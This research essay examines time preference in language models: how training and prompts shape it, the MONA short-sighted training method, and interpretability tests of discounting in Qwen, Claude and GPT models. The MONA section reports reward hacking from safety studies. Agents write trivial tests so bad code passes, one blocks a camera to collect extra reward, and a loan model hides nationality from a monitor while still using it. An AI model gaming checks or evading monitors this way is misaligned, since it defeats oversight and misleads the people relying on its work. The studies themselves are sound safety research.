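After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. If raters prefer advice to build up emergency savings over advice to book a holiday, training makes the savings advice more likely. A rater may take two minutes to score a plan that covers 30 years, so the model's reward for recommending patience arrives almost at once. A model can therefore learn to give patient advice in training episodes that last for a single answer. Because raters score the advice before its results are known, the model learns what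 they think will work.

Training the same original model on different examples and ratings could produce different time preferences, which may help explain why variants of Qwen3 choose differently between sooner and later rewards.

Training can also teach a model to write forecasts without teaching it to make reliable ones. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write a forecast and an estimated chance of success before acting. When they introduced this step only in the later stages of training, the agent learned the format, but its forecasts were often unreliable.

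They got better results on search and maths tasks with a 2-billion-parameter model by starting earlier in training. They inserted summaries of what happened next into records of past tasks, then trained the model on those records. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded forecasts that came true and penalised misplaced confidence. An agent that claimed a 90 per cent chance of success gained 0.99 points for its estimate if it succeeded and lost 0.81 if it failed. If it failed after claiming a 20 per cent chance, it lost only 0.04.

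A model trained on answers that mention long-term consequences might sound far-sighted while predicting those consequences badly. Better forecasts wouldn't determine its time preference, because a model can predict a long-term consequence accurately and still give it little weight.

The prompt then adds deadlines, roles and instructions without changing the model's parameters. Nguyen and colleagues made their apple-harvesting agents greedier or more restrained with a few sentences about future consequences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time preference was unstable across contexts, and they take this as a reason to control it directly instead of relying on training. If a sentence in the prompt can change a model's discount rate, a single value of k describes only some of the responses the model learned in training.

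### Why the objective's horizon need not become the model's own

In reinforcement learning, a program outside the model calculates a score and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The discount factor is a number in that program, and the model doesn't normally receive it as an input. Training can reinforce any internal computation that produces high-scoring behaviour, whether or not it includes a variable matching the discount factor.

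For example, in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to solve problems by writing out its reasoning. When they lowered the discount factor γ for the correctness reward, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

The delays were measured in tokens of reasoning, so the model's apparent impatience could be a learned habit of changing approach after a few unsuccessful lines, without a general preference for earlier rewards. A discount per token treats "ten days" and "ten years" almost identically, because the two phrases take up about the same space in an answer. To find out whether the model had also become less willing to wait for money, the researchers would have to offer it choices such as $50 today or $100 in 90 days.

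A model's time horizon can be longer or shorter than the one in its training objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. An agent trained with γ = 1 can learn to take shortcuts if its training tasks end before the bad effects appear. It could also learn a goal that extends beyond the episode, like the long-range goals Carlsmith worries about, even though the objective gives no weight to anything after the episode ends.

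### Making training short-sighted on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose short-sighted training as a safety measure to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score from an unwanted plan that needs at least two steps working together. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own code and then write bad code that passes them. Developers usually correct such behaviour after they notice it, but they may not notice a plan they can't understand.

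Their method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA sets γ to 0, which removes all later rewards, and adds a judgement about the future from an overseer:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person, a model or a set of written rules. It estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing the outcome.

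In the coding example, the patch earns 5 points now and the rebuild earns none. An overseer with perfect foresight would add 8 points to the patch and 16 to the rebuild for what follows each, so MONA would favour the rebuild by 16 to 13. An overseer who saw little benefit in the rebuild might add only 4 points to it, and MONA would then favour the patch. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval is perfect. If approval correctly reflects the results an expert would get from each point onward, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

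The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for valid, correct tests, but the reward didn't depend on whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on the training reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate, more thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it, and they acknowledge that this probably affected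 what it tried.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

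With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. It scored above 0.4, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the swap had little effect on its score.

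The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which the agent's intended task was to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then get rewards for pushing in both. MONA agents with accurate approval pushed in a single box. When the researchers lengthened the horizon over which training counted future rewards, agents blocked the camera more often. With less accurate approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good results without any reward hacking.

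MONA's protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The trained model learned to influence that copy's decisions through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected them again.

The method can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Their experiments don't measure how much useful performance MONA would lose on realistic work. In the loan task, the lost reward came from using nationality, which MONA was meant to prevent. They also tried an auction game, but it didn't test the method because agents with ordinary training never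 converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacking, but it doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. The agent could still plan multi-step hacks because of something it learned elsewhere in training. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

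In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet, since developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents now often cheat on the automated tests that check their work. This makes reward hacking a more pressing problem, but the report's examples include writing test answers directly into code, which MONA can't prevent when the agent does it in a single step.

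*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the possible remedies for deceptive agents, but the follow-up experiments are still small. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a preprint, reproduced the original contrast in the grid environment, then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a learned model. In the best calibrated pilot run, the agent showed no reward hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. Because the agent usually failed to do the task, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

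## What evidence would show that a system weighs the future in a stable and inspectable way?

A model's training objective doesn't determine its time preference, so researchers have to examine the model itself. A system weighs the future in a stable way if its choices respond to delays, amounts and deadlines but not to irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. Its weighing is inspectable if a person can find the internal signal behind those choices and use it to predict what the system will do.

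One prompt from Rios-Sialer and colleagues illustrates most of the difficulties. The model plays the head of a household and chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. The prompt can include a deadline, such as 8 months. Without a deadline, choosing the $500,000 looks patient, but several different procedures lead to that answer.

### Four ways to reach the same answer

The model might compute a discounted value for each option and take the higher one. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.0016, (a) is worth about $15,500 today and (b) about $73,100. A hyperbolic discounter takes (b) at any k, because (b) pays 25 times as much and takes only 20 times as long to arrive. An exponential discounter takes (a) if each year of delay removes more than about 29 per cent of the value. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about k from this one choice, and have to vary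 the amounts.

The model might instead compare $500,000 with $20,000 and 10 years with 6 months, then decide which difference matters more, without working out what either option is worth. It might also apply a cutoff rule, such as taking the larger sum whenever it is at least ten times the smaller. Or it might pick whichever option is listed last. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that list order often determined their model's answers when the prompt set a deadline.

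| Procedure | What the model has to represent | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value | One number per option, combining its amount and delay | Replacing an option with another of equal discounted value leaves the choice unchanged |
| Separate comparisons | The difference between the amounts and the difference between the delays | Researchers can alter the weight on delay without creating or changing a value for either option |
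| Cutoff rule | Which side of a threshold one quantity falls on | The choice flips at the threshold and ignores changes elsewhere |
| List order | The position or letter of an option | Swapping the options changes which sum the model picks |

A transformer reads a prompt in order, which gives researchers another clue about when it weighs the options. The model could compute a discounted value for (a) by the end of that line, but it can't compare the two amounts until it reaches (b). If a deadline comes after the options, the model can adjust for it only after reading the deadline.

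Studies of people make it a serious possibility that an AI system compares amounts with amounts and delays with delays, instead of discounting each reward for its delay. In *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017) hid the amounts and delays of two rewards behind boxes on a screen. The 193 participants could see each amount or delay only by moving the mouse over its box. About half mostly looked at an option's amount and then at the same option's delay, as someone who discounts would. The others mostly looked from one amount to the other, or from one delay to the other, and they were about 60 per cent more likely to choose the larger, later reward.

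In a second experiment with 207 people, Reeck and colleagues discouraged one of these search patterns by adding a one-second wait before a box opened. People who could easily compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays became more patient. The researchers estimated that these people would have wanted $820 today to give up $1,000 in a month, while the other group would have accepted $725. Only six participants guessed what the researchers had changed. People's discount rates for the same offers therefore depended on how they gathered the information.

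Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, fitted two models with the same number of parameters to people's choices and response times. One combined amount and delay within each option, and the other compared the two options' amounts and delays separately. The second model fit better for 107 of 117 people, and for 99 of 100 in a second sample, although its advantage was small for very impatient people. The weight a person gave to amounts was unrelated to the weight they gave to delays, so two people could have the same k for different reasons. If the same holds for a language model, measuring only k could miss two separate quantities that respond differently to training or steering.

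Neither study shows how a language model chooses, but researchers have tested rival hypotheses about the procedures models use internally for other tasks. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a workflow in which researchers write down a candidate algorithm and then search the network for each of its variables. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the language model Alpaca had to judge whether an amount fell between a lower and an upper bound. The researchers wrote four algorithms that all solve this task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone couldn't show which one, if any, it used. They tested the algorithms by swapping internal true-or-false values between runs.

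A model may also mix procedures. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it added three numbers. Many of its middle layers partly represented several quantities, and the paper proposes explanations in which the model uses different algorithms for different inputs. A model given the household prompt could likewise use a cutoff when the sums differ greatly and weigh the delays more carefully when the sums are close.

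### Linear probes

To train a linear probe on the household prompt, a researcher writes thousands of versions with different sums and delays, runs each through the model, and saves the residual stream at one layer and position as a list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total predicts a label, such as whether (b) pays out within a year. The researcher then tests the probe on new versions.

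High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) could often tell from an agent's activations which action was better even when the agent took the worse one. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may store it at another position or in a form that no single weighted sum can recover.

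Researchers often train a second probe on shuffled labels to check that the method isn't finding patterns in noise. This check can't rule out that the real probe merely responds to words like "quarter" or "decade". Rios-Sialer and colleagues' probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, but their real probe reached about 80 per cent at layer 0, where the model has done little processing.

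### Activation patching and gradient attribution

Patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as two versions of the household prompt with deadlines of 8 months and 8 decades. Only (a) delivers its benefit within 8 months, so a coherent model picks (a) in the first version and (b) in the second. The researcher measures the score for "a" minus the score for "b", which might be +3 with the 8-month deadline and −2 with the 8-decade one.

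To test whether a component can restore the choice of (a), the researcher saves its output from the 8-month prompt and inserts it while the model runs the 8-decade prompt. If the score difference rises from −2 to +1, the patch has restored 3 of the 5 points between the prompts, or 60 per cent. To test whether the component can disrupt that choice, the researcher inserts its output from the 8-decade prompt while the model runs the 8-month prompt. If the difference falls from +3 to −1, the patch has removed 4 of the 5 points, or 80 per cent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that restoring tests whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and disrupting tests whether it is necessary.

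The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads, separate units within an attention layer, both carry the deadline to the final position. If later layers need only one of them, restoring either head brings back the choice of (a), but disrupting only one changes nothing. Disrupting either head does break the choice if later layers need both, but then restoring one alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only one test could therefore miss both heads. Some components also compensate when others are disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

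Copying an activation from one prompt into another can fully restore the model's choice without showing how the model represents time. By the last layer, the residual stream at the final position determines the answer, so copying it always restores the choice. To test whether an activation represents the sooner option or only the letter "a", the researcher can copy it into a prompt that lists the sooner option, $20,000, as (b). If the activation represents "sooner", the model should move towards "b".

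Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. A pair that differs only in its deadlines can reveal where the model handles deadlines, but the researcher needs other pairs to study how it handles amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a component may not be the only cause even if patching it succeeds, and may still matter if patching it fails. It recommends patching unrelated components as a control.

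Patching everything separately is slow. A model with 36 layers has 72 attention and MLP outputs at each position, so a 150-token prompt would need 10,800 patched runs. Gradient attribution estimates all these effects at once. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the score is to each activation. The estimate for one component is:

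estimated effect = difference in its activation between the prompts × sensitivity of the score to it

Attribution assumes that the sensitivity stays constant. If an activation differs by 4 units and the sensitivity is 0.5, the estimated effect is 2. But if the score stops responding after the first unit, the true effect is only 0.5. Attribution is useful for deciding what to patch, which is how Rios-Sialer and colleagues use it, but it can't establish a cause by itself.

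### Steering

Patching copies an activation from another run, while steering adds a fixed direction. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer might concern what a team can deliver in 30 days and the other the position it wants in 10 years. They averaged the model's activations over each set of answers and subtracted:

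steering vector = average for long-term answers − average for short-term answers

They scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream as the model generated text. A positive strength should push the model towards long-term options and a negative strength towards short-term options. With the household prompt, a researcher could vary the sum in (b) and find the indifference point at each strength. Mráz and Shenk did much the same with other sums, using 768 questions for each setting, and compared their vector with a random vector of the same length.

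If the steering vector shifts the indifference point and random vectors don't, the direction has a specific effect on the choice. But the model may not use that direction when no vector is added, and the direction may not represent time. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and preventive, and their short-term ones more local and reactive, so adding the vector might make a model favour anything that sounds strategic.

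Both patching and steering can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods. The paper also constructed examples in which the altered state activated a hidden pathway and produced the behaviour the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. The risk is greatest with strong steering. The largest vectors Mráz and Shenk added were 36 to 63 per cent as long as the residual stream vector they changed, so effects that appear only at that strength are weak evidence about the model's normal computation.

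### Seven tests

A signal could pass any of these tests and fail the next. The tests cover the model's answers first, then its internal computation, and then its behaviour as an agent. The last test applies to every claim about reading a signal.

| | Test | A result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choices survive irrelevant rewording | Swapping or relabelling the options changes which sum the model picks |
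| 2 | Researchers can read out delay, amount and their combination | They can recover the amounts but not the delays where the model forms its answer, or both but no combination |
| 3 | Altering the signal shifts the indifference point by a predicted amount | The shift has the wrong size or direction, or a random change does as much |
| 4 | The signal works for new domains and delays | Researchers have to find a new signal for health, or for delays beyond a year |
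| 5 | Altering the signal leaves other abilities intact | The model also becomes worse at arithmetic or at telling which date comes first |
| 6 | The signal predicts an agent's later actions | It indicates a long-term choice, but the agent keeps taking shortcuts |
| 7 | The signal beats a baseline that reads only the text | A program that counts words predicts the choices equally well |

Researchers have to decide in advance which changes in wording are irrelevant. Option letters and list order clearly are, but "10 years" and "3,650 days" may carry different associations, so Mráz and Shenk used day counts where they could. People don't pass a strict version of this test. Reeck and colleagues' participants were more patient when the later reward was the default and they had to choose to bring it forward. It therefore helps to measure how much a new wording changes the discount rate, k. With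 k = 0.0016, a model is indifferent between $20,000 in 6 months and about $106,000 in 10 years. If a friendlier greeting raises the second figure to $225,000, k has quadrupled, and the model's time preference is not stable in any useful sense.

In the second test, the combination could be a discounted value for each option or the balance between two separate comparisons. Reading out a discounted value is less convincing than it sounds, because its logarithm is a simple difference:

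log V = log A − log(1 + kD)

If the model stores the two terms on the right separately, a linear probe can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. Zhu and colleagues' regression on Arithmetic-GPT had a similar weakness. Better evidence would be a place in the network where two options with the same discounted value but different amounts and delays produce similar activations.

The third test can then check whether the model uses that place. At k = 0.0016, $20,000 in 6 months and $42,600 in 3 years are both worth about $15,500 today. Suppose a researcher saves the activation that seems to hold the value of (a) from a prompt offering $42,600 in 3 years, and inserts it into the household prompt. The three possibilities predict different indifference points for (b):

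- If the activation holds the discounted value, the indifference point stays at about $106,000.
- If it holds only the amount, the model treats (a) as $42,600 in 6 months, and the point rises to about $226,000.
- If it holds only the delay, the model treats (a) as $20,000 in 3 years, and the point falls to about $50,000.

The indifference point would also stay at $106,000 if the activation had no effect. The researcher therefore also needs to swap in the activation from a prompt offering $40,000 in 6 months, which should double the indifference point to about $212,000. These figures are much harder to match than a vague prediction that steering will make the model "more patient."

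New delays matter in the fourth test because two discount curves can agree up to 180 days and differ greatly at ten years. New domains are harder to judge because a model could reasonably discount money and health at different rates. The value of k may therefore differ between them, but the same signal should still control the choice in both. Mráz and Shenk partially tested this by building a vector from answers in words and trying it on sums of money. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such transfer may fail because the arrangement of activations may change with the context, or because different prompts may need different steering strengths.

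Steering that damages other abilities can look like a change in time preference. If steering leaves a model unable to identify $500,000 as more than $20,000, the model may start choosing the earlier $20,000, and its measured discount rate will rise. Researchers can check for this by asking the model, at every steering strength, which sum is larger and which arrives first.

Steering models for other purposes often has side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 measurements of behaviours that the researchers hadn't meant to change, and found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases with no change. The harmful changes were also larger, accounting for 84.3 per cent of a measure that gives extra weight to large changes. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and no activation method was better overall than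 giving the model an instruction. A steering vector for patience that is meant to control a model therefore needs to work at least as well as an instruction to consider the long term, though such an instruction can't replace a vector meant to reveal how the model chooses.

For the sixth test, a researcher could record the signal when a coding agent first sees a faulty module, then use it to predict whether the agent will patch or rebuild the module 20 steps later. This prediction has to be more accurate than one based on the agent's written plan. Luo and colleagues report that agents chose worse actions than their activations would suggest, so a signal that works in a questionnaire may fail in this test.

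The text-only baseline in the last test can be simple. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common one, which counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, gives rare words more weight, and learns to predict the label from those weighted counts, as a probe does from activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) used four baselines in a study of authorship: short runs of characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length, and the average of the word representations before the network processes them. If a baseline like these predicts the label as well as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has worked out anything beyond the wording.

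The comparison can also show when a decision forms. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would intervene. Before the model reasoned in writing, the probes were only slightly better than a word-based classifier, but afterwards they were much better. The researchers chose which layer to probe using only the training data, because choosing it on the test data would have made the probes look better than they were.

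Word counts are too weak a baseline for the household prompt, where the numbers matter most. A better baseline would take the amounts, delays and deadline from the text and apply a discounting formula. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison in a navigation task, using straight-line grid distance, which ignores obstacles. An internal signal is most valuable where the formula is wrong, for example if the signal predicts which rewordings will change the model's choice.

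### Evidence from the human brain

Rios-Sialer and colleagues model their question on brain research and cite two kinds of study. *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (Kable and Glimcher, 2007) reports brain activity that tracks how much a person values a delayed reward. *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (Figner and colleagues, 2010) reports that stimulating the brain changed people's patience.

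The first finding resembles a successful probe, and the second resembles successful steering. As with those methods, neither result alone shows that the value signal drives the choice, because activity can track value without causing the choice, and stimulation can alter patience through attention or self-control without altering value. Researchers could connect the findings by showing that stimulation changes the value signal and that the choice changes with it by the expected amount.

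Even a reliable value signal might not show how people choose. Amasino and colleagues note that hyperbolic value functions match brain data well, but separate comparisons of amounts and delays fit their participants' choices better. Activity that rises with amount and falls with delay would be roughly consistent with both accounts. Reeck and colleagues add that averaging over people who use different strategies may blur distinct processes. A researcher who averages patching results over thousands of prompts runs the same risk if the model applies a cutoff on some prompts and weighs delays on others.

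Researchers can control a language model much more precisely than a brain. They can run the same choice twice, changing only one activation, while a person remembers the first attempt. But people in these experiments could receive the rewards they chose, and Reeck and colleagues paid one participant in every hundred. A language model has nothing at stake, so researchers need the agent test to learn whether the same signal affects choices that have consequences.

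## Are language models' choices between sooner and later stable?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude from a questionnaire that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people. But when they measured two of the same models by a second method, one discounted the future slightly more steeply than people, and the other had no measurable discount rate on most of the items.

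### Two measurements of one discount rate

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on Kirby, Petry and Bickel's questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one after 7 to 186 days. The models answered "now" or "later" in two roles. The default was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and the other was a heroin user in treatment. The researchers then took the discount rate, k, that agreed with the most answers.

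The second method kept today's sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times today's, at which the model switched from "now" to "later". If a model that can have $31 today switches when the offer for waiting 7 days reaches $62, its discount rate on that item is (62/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.14.

| Model and role | k from the questionnaire | Items with a switch | Median k at the switch |
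|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 |

On the questionnaire, people without addiction had a discount rate (k) of 0.013, and heroin users had one of 0.025. Claude and Gemini both scored 0.0016, but the researchers did not run the search on them.

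Qwen3-4B in its default role discounts about a fifth as steeply as people without addiction on the questionnaire, but its median discount rate (k) in the search is slightly higher than theirs. Playing a heroin user makes Qwen3-8B less patient on the questionnaire but far more patient in the search. Nobody ran the search on the human participants, so only the questionnaire compares models and people with the same method.

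But the questionnaire can give a low k to a model that ignores delay. Its items are grouped into nine levels by break-even rate, and the percentage premium for waiting rises with each level. An item at the lowest level offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and one at the highest offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. Suppose a model ignores the delay and waits whenever the later sum is at least 17 per cent larger. It would take the money today on nine items and wait on the other 18, exactly as an agent with k = 0.0016 would, and it would get a perfect score for consistency. The search would reveal this rule, because the model's implied k would fall from 0.024 for a one-week wait to 0.0009 for a 186-day wait.

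It is also unclear how to interpret the items on which the search found no switch. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switch as extreme impatience, meaning that the model chose "now" even at 20 times the sum. That can't explain all 19 missing switches for Qwen3-8B in its default role. Its questionnaire answers agreed with k = 0.0016 on 25 items, so it must have chosen to wait on at least 16. The search found a switch on only eight items, so on at least eight others the model had accepted the original offer to wait and still had no switch. Either it kept waiting when the premium shrank to nothing, or it refused a large sum after accepting a smaller one. The paper gives an example of the first kind from another condition, in which Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. We can learn little about the model from a median over the eight items that had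 a switch.

The spread of k across items is better evidence of incoherence than the finding that a one-dollar difference could reverse a choice, which the researchers also count against the models. For Qwen3-4B in its default role, k had a median of 0.018 and reached 0.657 on one item. Any chooser that always gives the same answer to the same question has to switch at some particular dollar amount, if it switches at all. These models always gave the same answer because the researchers had them pick the most probable word at each step.

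Asking the models to reason in writing before answering changed the results again. Qwen3-4B then switched on 10 items in its default role, down from 26. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and on the same item it had earlier mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. Qwen3-8B's switches rose from 8 to 12. In some cases a model argued for one option in its written reasoning and then chose the other.

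### Does a longer wait need a larger reward?

*Sparks of Rationality* varied the delay and the premium for waiting separately in the same two sizes of Qwen3, and estimated how each affected the chance of waiting. With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for longer delays, which is the reverse of discounting. Qwen3-8B needed a larger one, as discounting predicts, although it discounted short delays only weakly. Turning off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning changed the premium it needed for each extra day.

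Qwen3-8B gave the more orderly results here, whereas Qwen3-4B did in the search. Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. One of the two question sets spread seven delays over 14 sooner amounts in each price band, so each delay appeared with only two premiums per band. The other set crossed every delay with every amount, but no payment in it was more than six weeks away.

The evidence of orderly discounting is better for a larger model, GPT-4o. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months, and estimated an indifference point for each delay. GPT-4o's points lay close to a hyperbolic curve. As models got larger, the hyperbolic formula fitted better and the exponential formula fitted worse.

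The smooth curve shows that GPT-4o's answers varied systematically with delay when the immediate sum was $1,000 and the question had this form, but the curve could shift if the question were asked in another form. Qwen3-4B's answers were also fairly regular within the questionnaire, where 89 per cent of them agreed with a single value of k. However, that value mispredicted the model's typical switch point by a factor of seven.

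### Thirty models and a deadline

A discount rate has no correct value, so it is hard to tell an unusual time preference from a mistake. Adding a deadline solves this problem because it can make one answer wrong. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. The prompts either had no deadline or used one of nine, from 1 month to 50 years. They also varied in how they described the situation (eight versions), how they labeled the options (two styles) and which option came first. Each model answered all 960 combinations, including 96 at each deadline.

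With a deadline of 1, 2 or 5 years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model that follows the deadline should always choose it.

| Model | Chose the later sum, at 1, 2 and 5 years | Made the same choice in both orders, at 1, 2 and 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47%, 50%, 53% | 6%, 0%, 6% |
| Hybrid Qwen3-4B | 55%, 82%, 92% | 23%, 65%, 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
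| GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1%, 3% | 100%, 98%, 94% |

The hybrid Qwen3-4B can answer with or without written reasoning, and in this comparison it answered without it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version from July 2025, only answers without written reasoning. The researchers looked for the internal source of the choice in this later version.

The 50 per cent in the first row reflects the order of the options, not random guessing. At 2 years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 changed its choice in all 48 pairs that differ only in order, because it took whichever option came first. A model choosing at random would have changed its choice in about half of them. The size of the later sum ($100,000 or $500,000) and the labels made almost no difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the model as stable outside the range from 1 to 5 years, but with a one-month deadline, when neither payment arrives in time, it made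 the same choice in only 31 per cent of pairs.

The hybrid model makes a different mistake. It chose the later sum in 14 per cent of prompts with a 6-month deadline and in 92 per cent with a 5-year deadline. At 5 years, it mostly chose the later sum regardless of the order in which the options were presented. Its choices therefore depend on the length of the deadline but not on whether the money arrives before it. The model may associate long deadlines with long-term options without comparing the dates.

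The paper suggests that training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer only without reasoning replaced this gradual response with a kind of lookup table. This explanation is a guess, because developers can change many things between two releases and the researchers did not vary the parts of the training separately.

Of the 30 models, only ones that companies offer through an API took the $20,000 in 95 to 100 per cent of these prompts. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer took it less than half the time. A more explicit deadline might help them. In the paper's detailed example, the prompt includes the instruction to "select the option that provides the greatest benefit for this time horizon". An investor's time horizon can also mean how far ahead the investor is thinking, so a small model could take "5 years" as a sign that long-term options suit this person. The prompt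 could instead state that the household needs the money within 5 years and that a later payment would be worthless. If the model still chose the later payment, the ambiguity would not explain that choice.

### What the models choose without a deadline

With no deadline, both Qwen models chose the later sum in at least 96 per cent of prompts, and the order of the options made little difference. This apparently stable preference for the long term doesn't fit the discount rate from the questionnaire. With k = 0.0025, $20,000 in 6 months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in 10 years about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should have taken the $20,000. It took the $100,000 in 31 of 32 prompts. With k = 0.018, its median from the search, it should have preferred the $20,000 even more strongly.

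An agent chooses the $100,000 only if its k is below about 0.0015. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so a lower k for $100,000 than for $50 would not be strange in itself. But researchers who used the questionnaire to predict the model's investment advice would have got this choice wrong.

Larger sums made little difference to the Qwen models because they already chose the later payment nearly every time. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment more often when the amount was larger, in 20 of 32 prompts at $100,000 and in all of them at $300,000 and $500,000.

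Averages can hide order bias. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was listed second. Haiku chose the later sum 100 per cent of the time when it came second and 23 per cent when it came first; for Sonnet, the figures were 94 and 17 per cent. Across all prompts, Haiku chose the later sum 62 per cent of the time and Sonnet 55 per cent, which suggests a mild preference for waiting. A researcher who always listed the sooner payment first, as many questionnaires do, would have concluded that both models were extremely patient. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by contrast, chose the first option when given a deadline of 1 to 5 years.

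### Does Claude reason about the deadline or follow a cutoff?

The Claude models almost always took the $20,000 at deadlines under 10 years, then switched to the larger sum at 10 years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models apply a cutoff, choosing the short-term option for anything under 10 years, and don't reason about whether the money will arrive.

The data don't support this conclusion, because the later payment always came in 10 years. A model that compared the payment dates with the deadline would also take the $20,000 when the deadline was 1, 2 or 5 years, and could switch to the larger sum when it was 10. By the paper's standard, the larger sum is the right choice for deadlines of 10 years or more, and Claude Opus 4.7 took it in 97 to 100 per cent of those prompts. The paper calls GPT-5.4 the model closest to rational, yet it took the larger sum in only 82 per cent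 of prompts with a 50-year deadline.

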